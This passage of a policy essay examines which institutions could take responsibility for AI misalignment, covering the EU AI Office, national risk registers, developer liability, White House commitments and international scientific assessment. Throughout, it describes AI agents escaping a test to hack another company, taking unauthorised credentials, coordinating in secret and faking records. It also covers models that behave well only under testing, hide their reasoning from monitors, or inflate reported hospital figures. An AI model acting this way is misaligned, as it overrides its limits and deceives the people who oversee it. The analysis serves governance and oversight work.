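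Another objection is that the system relies on developers to assess themselves. They write their own frameworks, define their own risk tiers and run most of the tests. Other regulators also depend on companies, sometimes with fatal results. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the 737 MAX's safety certification, and two of the planes crashed within five months.

The Office has some advantages over a regulator that sees only one company's work. It receives frameworks from several competing developers, so it can ask why one of them tolerates a risk that the others do not. It can also run its own evaluation if it doubts what a company has told it. However, if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the developer may report in good faith that the model is safe. The Office would discover the deception only if its evaluators were better than the developer's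 or had a method the developer had not tried, and it has not yet shown publicly that it can detect such deception.

Politics may also limit how firmly the Office acts. It is part of the Commission, which negotiates trade with the United States and wants more AI investment in Europe. President Trump has threatened tariffs over European technology rules, and the Digital Omnibus has already delayed other parts of the Act in the name of simplification. Officials might hesitate to restrict an American model if they expected American tariffs in return.

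The evidence for this is mixed so far. The EU imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies in the last week of July, as McNeil reports, and the Omnibus left the rules on systemic risk intact. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's first tool, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Four months is too short a time to tell whether dialogue is the quickest way to get useful information from engineers or will turn into a habit of avoiding confrontation.

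### Which tasks the Office performs

The Office does part of the job of noticing misalignment. It receives safety frameworks, model reports and whistleblower tips, so it has more ways to learn of a problem than any other body considered so far. But it relies on companies to report most incidents, and the harm threshold lets them leave near misses unreported.

The AI Office has all the legal powers it needs to assess the risk, including access to model weights and the right to appoint outside experts, but it has published nothing comparable to the UK AI Security Institute's studies of how models behave.

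The EU AI Office stands out in prevention because, unlike the testing institutes and the cybersecurity agencies, it can require a developer to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control before releasing a model, and then fine the developer if it fails to. This power is fairly secure for models on the EU market, uncertain for models in internal use, and probably absent for early testing.

The AI Office would be of limited help in an emergency. It can order a developer to withdraw a model, but that would not stop an agent that had already copied itself to other computers. The Office has no team that defends networks, so national response teams would have to deal with the agent.

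The Office is partly accountable for the result. Virkkunen must answer questions from members of the European Parliament, one of whom asked this year whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign, though not an individual commissioner, and EU courts can overturn the Commission's decisions. If a misaligned model on the European market caused a disaster, people could reasonably ask Virkkunen what the Office had known and why it had not acted. Blaming the Office for a disaster caused by a prototype would be less fair, because the Act may not let it examine prototypes.

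Premise 4 is therefore false in the EU for the most capable models on the market. The AI Office is responsible for misalignment in those models, although it is understaffed and has barely begun to use its powers. The premise may still hold for models that developers have not released, and legislators could settle this by stating in the Act that its duties cover testing and internal use.

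## Emergency planners and national risk registers

The AI Office could order a developer to withdraw a model, but it could do little for the hospitals and banks that copies of the model had already disrupted. Emergency planners prepare for such disruption by deciding who will take charge, who will warn the public and how essential services will keep running. They plan for floods and heatwaves as well as terrorist attacks, so they can act even when there is no wrongdoer, enemy or faulty product.

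However, preparing for a disaster is a different job from preventing one. If a dangerous germ escaped from a laboratory in England, the health department would lead the response, but the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace regulator, is responsible for preventing such leaks. A government could prepare well for a loss of control over AI while doing nothing to make it less likely.

### How a national risk register works

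A national risk register lists the emergencies that a government thinks could seriously harm the country. Britain keeps a classified list, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register.

The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments, assigns each risk to a lead department, usually the one that already makes policy on the subject. The Treasury, for example, leads on disruption to financial services. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026), the lead department estimates how much harm the risk would do and how likely it is to occur in the next two to five years. Panels of experts review the estimates. Departments plan for each risk using a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version of the event that is still plausible.

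On paper, a lead department comes close to being a risk owner. *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (UK Government, 2023) gives lead departments responsibility for anticipating, assessing, preventing, preparing for, responding to and recovering from their risks. Ministers answer to Parliament for how well their departments do this. If it is unclear who should lead in an emergency, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on which department to choose and, if necessary, takes charge until one is chosen.

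The same document lists 46 types of emergency, some of them very specific. For example, the Met Office identifies the risk of volcanic eruptions that disrupt air traffic, and the transport department prepares for them. None of the 46 concerns AI, although the government left out a few types for national security reasons.

A plan can also fail because it assumes the wrong scenario. Britain based its worst case for a pandemic on influenza until Covid-19, and planners have since widened it to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread. They could make a similar mistake with AI. A plan for an agent that copies itself between servers would be of little use against one that stays where it is and manipulates the people who rely on it.

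### Where Britain lists loss of control

In February 2026, Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. He did not commit to including them, but replied that the 2025 register described the challenges of AI as a "chronic risk" and that the science department had its own AI risk register, which included these scenarios.

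The UK Government distinguishes acute risks, which are events severe enough to need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which are long-term problems that gradually damage the economy, national security or people's way of life. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025, covers 26 chronic risks, including biodiversity loss and skills shortages. The entry on AI notes that advances may outpace safety measures, and discusses biased outputs, disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks and lost jobs. It does not mention loss of control or name a department responsible for the risk.

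The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the current edition, does not seem to have changed this. Defence Online (2026) reports that it added seven risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes several, including cyber attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems, election interference, and a widespread digital outage. None of the risks it describes is a loss of control over AI. The classified list may differ, since the government does not publish everything on it.

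The digital outage scenario might help anyway, because a hospital whose computers have failed needs paper records whether the cause is a faulty update or a rogue agent. But engineers repairing a faulty update can assume it won't react to what they do, while a rogue agent might steal the new passwords or move to the backup system.

The science department therefore held the loss-of-control scenarios, but what it did with them is unclear. Narayan (2025), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, wrote that the department managed the national risks related to its work through its own processes. In February 2026, another question was about what mechanisms coordinated preparation for loss of control across government. Narayan replied in March, describing the AI Security Institute's research but not naming a mechanism.

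In July, a new prime minister abolished the science department. The UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes* says that AISI and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, but it does not mention the AI risk register. The register probably moved with AI strategy, though the government does not seem to have confirmed this. Narayan became AI minister, with the right to attend cabinet, and works across the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*.

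The Cabinet Office now contains both the government's main experts on misalignment and its central emergency planners, which should make it easier for them to work together. It also has a new AI Taskforce that is meant to generate economic growth from AI, so it has some of the conflict of interest that the science department had.

The government began preparing more seriously after the incidents of summer 2026, one of which involved AISI's own agents. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) named loss of control as a risk that planned cybersecurity legislation might cover. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre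 are working out how to respond to such incidents, which officials think could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are used to. The government is also considering how companies could report near misses.

This is more than any other emergency planning system is known to have done about AI agents. It also supports Wiener's explanation of neglect better than the American evidence did, because the money came after incidents that made the danger familiar. The form of the response still fits Wilson's account. Narayan told Parliament that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, and much of the new work builds on cybersecurity law and institutions. No minister seems to have said publicly which department would lead if people lost control of an AI system.

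### The American law on catastrophic risk

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022, as part of the annual defence bill. The Act requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess events that could set back civilisation worldwide. It lists threats such as nuclear war and pandemics, along with intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies. The inclusion of accidental threats makes the mandate wide enough to cover misalignment.

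The Act also requires FEMA to supplement federal emergency plans with a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe. The government then has to test that strategy in an exercise.

The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment for the government and published it in October 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covered AI alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. RAND warned that AI could make some of the other dangers worse and destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure. It also raised the possibility of human disempowerment, which is close to a permanent loss of control.

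There are few signs that this assessment led to any preparation for AI. No publicly known federal response plan covers loss of control. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to the guides that federal agencies use to respond to cyber incidents, but this leaves the subject with cybersecurity agencies.

In March 2025, President Trump ordered officials to develop a national risk register to cover "natural and malign" risks to infrastructure. AI misalignment does not clearly fit either category, because it is not a natural hazard and can cause harm that nobody intended. Officials could stretch the wording to include it, but the order gives them no particular reason to.

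The Act's timetable is also poorly suited to AI. It requires a new assessment only every ten years, but models became far better at copying themselves in two years.

FEMA could still help without a special plan, though it would have no particular ability to stop a rogue AI agent. Under the Stafford Act, the main American disaster law, a president can declare an emergency whenever states need federal help to save lives or protect property. If an agent cut off a city's water, FEMA could send bottled water before anyone established what the agent was or who was to blame.

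### Deciding when an incident is an emergency

Planners can use the height of a river to decide when to respond to a flood. A study for RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

The study examines what it would take to detect the problem, escalate it to people who can act, and contain it. Detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently when tested. Companies' safety frameworks are inconsistent on escalation. Firewalls and malware detection are essential for containment but may not be enough, particularly if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

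Somani and colleagues would divide responsibility between governments and developers rather than give it to one body. Governments would agree a definition with developers, consider compulsory reporting and protect whistleblowers. Developers would write and rehearse the escalation procedures and prepare ways to contain their models. This division is sensible, since only the developer can act in the first minutes, but it leaves open who decides that an incident has become a public emergency. OpenAI's responders had to make a similar judgement on 27 June, when they let the test continue.

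*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, is an attempt to fill part of this gap. It applies a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts first list the events they would expect to see if a threat were growing, called indicators, and then look for documented cases of those events, called indications.

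IST's seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goals that work in training but cause harm in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The report finds evidence of all seven in experiments, academic research or real use, and proposes a scale of warning levels.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation |
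| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have broken down, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring at scale |

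The Hugging Face attack shows how hard the scale would be to apply. OpenAI's agents acquired credentials they had no right to, secretly coordinated with each other, faked parts of their records and harmed another company. That matches much of level 4. But the agents were in a controlled test, which is the setting for level 1. Officials using the scale would need a rule for tests that end up affecting the real world.

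IST itself plans to keep monitoring the risk, and addresses its framework to policymakers, companies and researchers in general. It does not propose a lead agency when it describes its method. A warning system like this works best if someone is required to respond when the level rises, but nobody has that duty yet.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) offers another scale, with three degrees of loss of control separated by severity and persistence. A "deviation" causes some harm but falls below the economic threshold that American officials use for national-level events. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. A "strict" one is permanent and as severe as possible. Emergency planners would probably be most useful in bounded cases, since deviations are too small for them and a strict loss of control leaves no recovery to plan for. The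 Hugging Face attack did limited financial damage and would probably count as a deviation, so planners who waited for the national threshold would have ignored it.

Exercises could show whether officials would recognise an emergency in time, but there have been few on this subject. IST ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis, with elements of a loss-of-control incident. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that these revealed a gap in people's knowledge of what losing control could lead to. The result is not very surprising, because IST already suspected that policymakers knew little about this and ran the exercises to test that suspicion. Britain has held its largest ever national exercise for a pandemic, but there appears to be no public record of a comparable one for AI.

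### What California's emergency office can do with a report

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

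The office must review developers' reports, and it can pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027, it must publish an annual summary that doesn't name companies. The largest developers also have to send it confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries give the office some information about models that aren't sold, which may fall outside the EU's rules.

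The law does not let the office order a developer to stop a test, hand over a model or fix a problem. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is limited to $1 million per violation. The summaries also contain only what a developer has noticed, so they would omit any problem that a model had hidden from the developer.

The office therefore receives reports more than it takes responsibility for the risk. It could become more useful if it employed people who understood the reports and could call a developer with questions. But if the office was right that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, even skilled staff would have learned nothing about it through compulsory reporting.

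### A failure with no moment of emergency

Suppose that over five years most British hospitals let AI agents order medicines, arrange staff rotas and report on waiting times. All the agents run on the same model, which learned in training that good results keep it in use. Each month the agents report slightly better figures than the true ones. Hospitals stop employing the people who used to do this work, and managers start to use the agents' figures to check the agents. When an auditor finds the discrepancy, the hospitals cannot switch the agents off without interrupting the supply of medicines.

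Patients would have been harmed for years, but no single day would have been bad enough for officials to declare an emergency. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think gradual loss, in which AI systems slowly gain influence over social and economic decisions, is more likely. If they are right, emergency planning is designed for sudden loss of control, the less likely of the two.

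A lead department would struggle to put the hospital case on the acute register, because it would need to define an event and estimate its likelihood within two to five years, and the case has no clear point at which control is lost. The analysis of chronic risks suits the case better because it allows for slow change, but it doesn't require anyone to write and rehearse a plan.

Planners do deal with some slow disasters. Drought is on the British list of emergencies, and water companies have plans to restrict water use as reservoirs fall. Antibiotic resistance is one of the 26 chronic risks, and Britain has a national plan for it. People can measure both problems before they become crises. In the hospital example, the agents produce the measurements, so somebody would have to audit the hospitals' figures independently and test the model, which is work for a health regulator and a testing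 institute.

### What to ask of emergency planners

Emergency planners have the best claim to lead the part of the response that protects the public. A cybersecurity agency could lead on stopping a rogue agent while planners kept hospitals supplied and told people what was happening. Planners have only weak powers over the agent itself. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations, but these may have little effect on a developer in California. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience found, according to Whittaker's summary, that the government lacks the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. This suggests that ministers should fill this gap before they need the powers.

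Planners would notice little on their own, because they depend on reports from companies, victims and other agencies, but they could contribute more to assessment. The 2026 register gives the chance of a digital outage as anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, so a government can list a risk without knowing how likely it is. Expert disagreement about loss of control is therefore a weak reason to leave it off the register. If it were listed, a department would have to write down its estimate and defend it to independent reviewers.

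Having a lead department works least well for prevention. The department is supposed to prevent its risks as well as prepare for them, but that duty gives it no power over AI developers. The health department can rely on a workplace regulator to inspect laboratories, while Britain has no equivalent regulator for the companies that train advanced models.

Adding loss of control to the British register would still take little effort, and it would give Parliament a minister to question about preparations. Listing a risk does not guarantee good preparations, as the influenza plan showed, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has criticised the lead-department model itself. But the register's history gives some support to premise 1. Emergency planners' mission covers disasters of every kind, so they could have prepared for a loss of control, but they seem to have done little about it while it was missing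 from the list of emergencies that departments had to plan for.

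## AI developers as owners, through voluntary commitments and liability

AI developers could own misalignment themselves, and looking for a public body to own it may be the wrong approach. Carmakers and chemical companies manage many of the dangers they create, and the law makes them pay when they hurt someone. If AI developers worked on similar terms, courts could do much of the work of a specialist agency.

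### Why the creator of a risk might be its best owner

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, because they have the training records, the unreleased versions and most of the relevant experts. They can also change how they train a model and can usually switch it off. In O'Flaherty's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an article for the International Bar Association, the lawyer Fiona Phillips says that governments lack developers' expertise and awareness of what happens inside models. She is complaining about an imbalance of power, but this gap is also a reason to leave safety decisions to the companies.

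Developers can also act quickly. Anthropic paused training in late July 2026 after its models hacked outside organisations. It then built a tool that monitors a model's actions and blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. A regulator would probably have needed much longer to design and impose such a measure.

Liability is meant to give developers a financial reason to prevent harm from misalignment. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For misalignment, that will usually be the developer. If a $1 million precaution prevents $3 million of expected harm, a company that has to pay for the harm will take the precaution without anyone telling it to.

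In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works well when companies understand a risk better than regulators do. Regulation works better when a company could do more harm than it can pay for, or when its victims are unlikely to sue successfully. Misalignment can meet all three of these conditions, so the case for liability depends on the kind of harm.

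### What six companies promised at the White House

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a set of voluntary commitments at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while President Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). It treats developers as the owners of the risk, stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

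Two of the promises directly concern loss of control. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to give its oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into systems. Outside evaluators then assess the company, and an independent committee of its board reviews internal reports on how well the controls work.

The board committee might have helped at OpenAI. Duball cites a New York Times report that the company ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack. Giving oversight staff more authority might have helped less, since OpenAI's responders already had the power to stop the test.

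No public body is responsible for checking that the companies keep their commitments. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the commitments "morally binding". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but did not mention the FTC, which might be able to treat a broken promise as deception. The three agencies he named mostly pursue human wrongdoers, as one would expect from premise 2 of the ownership argument.

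Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more favourable. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the document as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, although it leaves open other questions about governing advanced AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start.

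Self-regulation has worked fairly well in at least one dangerous industry, nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and presses the worst performers to improve. But according to the political scientist Joseph Rees in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant for years, and the company took the criticism seriously only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant. AI developers have promised to accept outside audits, but no American regulator backs the auditors in the same way.

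### Lawsuits instead of rules

The Trump administration expects lawsuits to substitute for a regulator. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules.

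This policy works only if existing law covers rogue agents. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, and yet "no one could be liable under current law." If he is right, Congress would have to change the law before lawsuits could keep developers careful, and Trump opposes federal legislation on AI.

The day after the White House meeting, a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI. Three of the witnesses wanted different things from Congress.

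Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest and now runs the AI Futures Project, was most concerned about companies using AI to do AI research. He thought there was a 50% chance that they would automate this research by the end of 2028, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). He asked Congress to make developers disclose their incident logs, the computing power they devote to alignment and control, and information that would help others predict how fast models will improve. He also wanted the government to move computing power away from automated AI research.

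Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research proposed giving independent researchers access to models, including those that only employees use. He also asked for compulsory monitoring and human-readable records of models' reasoning. He warned that within 12 months models might develop a language that humans do not understand, which would make such records much less useful.

Paul Ohm of Georgetown University put more weight on liability. He thought state tort law, which lets people sue over wrongs such as negligence, and the FTC's powers could already support some cases. But he wanted Congress to let victims of an agent's cyber attack use the federal hacking law to sue the agent's developer or the business that deployed it. LaCasse reports that for serious injuries and deaths he recommended strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took reasonable care.

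Strict liability is particularly useful for misalignment because a court would not have to decide whether the developer could have made the model safer. The developer would have to pay either way, so the court could leave that judgement to it. But strict liability might discourage useful products as well as reckless ones. Several Republicans at the hearing worried that the United States would fall behind China, although they were talking about AI regulation in general.

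Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn mainly asked that outsiders be able to see what is happening inside a developer before anyone gets hurt. Liability does not provide this, because a lawsuit can normally force a company to hand over records only after someone has a claim.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October, Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the federal hacking law, which mostly requires intent. 葉 describes three main provisions:

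- An operator would face criminal and civil liability for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would face the same liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

Murphy said that executives could even go to prison.

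The words "should have known" would remove much of the difficulty over intent. OpenAI, for example, could hardly have denied knowing that its agents could hack, since it was testing their ability to do so. The dispute would be over whether its sandbox was a reasonable safeguard. But Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, told Johnson that amending the law in general might not help, because hacking statutes are supposed to be neutral about technology.

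The bill is also narrow, since it deals only with hacking and would not apply to misalignment that involves no break-in.

The senators' bill is not law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, says they have introduced it, while LaCasse says they announced plans to do so. There appears to be no public record of a vote.

Two other proposals would cover more than hacking. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc adds that it would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. This would help victims who aren't customers, such as Hugging Face. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims (Senator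 Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

### A break-in with a known source

Liability should work best when everyone knows which company's agent did the damage. The Hugging Face attack is a good test because OpenAI has admitted that its agents were responsible.

It has already led to a class action in San Francisco. Duball reports that the claimants rely on California's computer-access law and argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. A California law in force since January 2026 supports this argument, because it bars developers from claiming in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and named misalignment among the possible causes of harm.

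Liability could plausibly make developers more careful about incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but the incentive may be small. The attack did limited financial damage, and compensation normally reflects the harm that occurred rather than the harm that could have occurred. OpenAI could pay for all of Hugging Face's losses without paying anything for the risk that its agents would do something far worse next time.

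The threat of lawsuits may also discourage developers from investigating thoroughly or disclosing what they find, unless the law requires them to report. If it does, someone in government would have to receive the reports and check that they are complete.

### A harm that nobody can trace

Suppose an AI agent wipes a bank's customer records and deletes the logs. Investigators conclude that no human directed the agent and that it could have been running any of four developers' models. In an ordinary American civil case, the bank has to show that a particular defendant probably caused the damage. If the four developers are equally likely to be responsible, the chance for each is 25%, so the bank loses against all of them.

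Courts have sometimes relaxed this rule. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy could not prove which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's share of the market.

This approach suits AI less well. The companies in *Sindell* sold essentially the same drug, whereas one developer's models may be much more likely to misbehave than another's. If the bank recovered by market share, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless rival of the same size, and neither would gain much by improving its models. One of the four models might also have downloadable weights, in which case anyone could have been running it.

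A court could make up for untraceable cases by raising damages in the cases that victims can prove. If victims can trace only one incident in twenty, the developer should pay twenty times the harm for that one, so that it bears the full cost on average. Nineteen parts of that would be punitive damages. But in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. Legislators could set fines instead, but somebody would still have to estimate how many incidents go undetected. That is harder when agents can tamper with their own records, as some of OpenAI's did on a small scale.

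### A catastrophe larger than the company

Suppose a developer could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, and a safety measure would reduce the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year from 1% to 0.5%. If the catastrophe would cause damage *D*, the measure prevents an expected loss of 0.005 × *D*. The developer's own expected saving equals that amount only if *D* is no more than $100 billion. For any greater damage, the saving stays at 0.005 × $100 billion, or $500 million.

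| Damage from the catastrophe | Expected harm the measure prevents | Expected payments the company avoids |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $500 million |
| $10 trillion | $50 billion | $500 million |

A $1 billion safety measure that prevents $5 billion in expected harm from a trillion-dollar catastrophe is well worth taking. But a company that considers only its legal liability would lose $500 million by taking it. Neither strict liability nor larger damages would help, because the company already expects to lose everything it has in such a catastrophe.

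A real developer may be able to pay less in damages than its market value suggests, because much of that value consists of expected profits, which would probably disappear after a catastrophe. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, there might be no working court to hear a claim.

Compulsory insurance would raise the limit somewhat. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which together provide roughly $16 billion. Insurers also have a reason to inspect their customers and charge careless ones more. But they would struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened, and none could cover a loss of trillions of dollars.

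Weil proposed a more ambitious remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a developer causes a modest harm that could easily have been an uninsurable disaster, he would let courts add punitive damages that reflect the risk of that disaster. OpenAI might then have had to pay for the danger its agents revealed as well as for Hugging Face's repairs. This is probably the best way to extend liability to catastrophes, because the company pays while it still has money. But judges and juries would have to estimate the probability of an event that experts disagree about. The remedy would also fail if a model behaved well until it was too late to stop it, since there would be no earlier case to punish.

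### Whether a developer can answer to itself

Developers have reasons besides liability to be careful. Their executives and staff would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, and many took their jobs partly because they worry about one. A company with good internal controls might therefore take the billion-dollar measure anyway.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November 2026, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared executives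 would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

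Mills' report weakens the argument that developers should be responsible for misalignment because they know their models best. Her sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Developers may understand their models better than any government does and still not understand them well enough to control them. Her two dozen sources are anonymous, though, and too few to show how common these doubts are.

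The report also describes a debate over whether to reserve future models for internal use. Doing so would protect customers, but outsiders would have less to observe. Internal models can also still do harm, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

Some decisions are also too big for one company, because a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Sam Altman of OpenAI has promoted his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for a slower pace. Companies have sought an exemption from antitrust law, but Hawley told the hearing that they should not get one and accused them of wanting to write their own regulations.

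A developer can hold its staff accountable, but it can't fully hold itself accountable for the result. Its board may overrule a worried engineer, and the people who would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe have no vote on it.

| Task | How well developers perform it |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Partly: they see far more than outsiders, but OpenAI failed to connect several warnings and models may conceal problems |
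| Assessing | Partly: they have the best access and expertise, but they judge their own products |
| Preventing | Partly: they can retrain or withhold a model, but in the United States little compels them to when it is costly, and they cannot bind their rivals |
| Responding | Mostly: they can shut down models on their own computers, but not copies elsewhere |
| Answering for the result | Weakly: they answer to shareholders, and to courts for harm that victims can prove and the company can afford |

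Developers would have to do most of the daily work under any arrangement. Stronger liability would give them a reason to prevent ordinary, traceable accidents, which would leave a public body with less to do. But the search for hidden problems would still fall to the auditors that developers promised the White House they would accept, and those auditors have no public authority.

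## International scientific bodies as assessors of the risk

Several international groups of scientists study misalignment without working for a developer or a single government. Their reports help the many countries that have no testing institute of their own. As assessors, these groups are expected to state what is known about a risk and how certain it is. A body responsible for the risk must also act on that knowledge and answer for the result.

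An assessor may have done its job well even if the disaster happens, which is rarely true of the risk's owner. Italian courts had to separate the two roles after an earthquake killed about 300 people in L'Aquila in 2009. In 2012, a judge convicted six scientists and a civil protection official of manslaughter because their statements before the earthquake had been too reassuring. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 but only shortened the sentence of the official, who had told residents that there was no danger.

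### How the climate panel works

The best-known international scientific assessment body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. It reviews published studies and does no research of its own. Governments and other organisations nominate scientists, and the panel's elected leaders choose volunteer authors from among them. The authors use a standard vocabulary for certainty, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Other experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors and received about 78,000 comments.

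Government delegates then approve a summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors can reject any change that contradicts the full report. The procedure is slow, but a government cannot easily disown a summary it has approved. The procedure also lets governments remove material they dislike. In 2014, delegates cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the charts stayed in the full report.

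The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave negotiators a common basis for the UN climate convention of 1992, and later reports informed the Paris Agreement. However, the panel has no power over emissions. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have grown by more than 60% since 1990. They might have grown faster without the panel, but its record suggests that governments can accept a thorough assessment and still do too little.

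### The International AI Safety Report

The closest equivalent to the IPCC for AI is a regular scientific report that governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content, so governments could not strike out sentences as they can at the IPCC. The experts made no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

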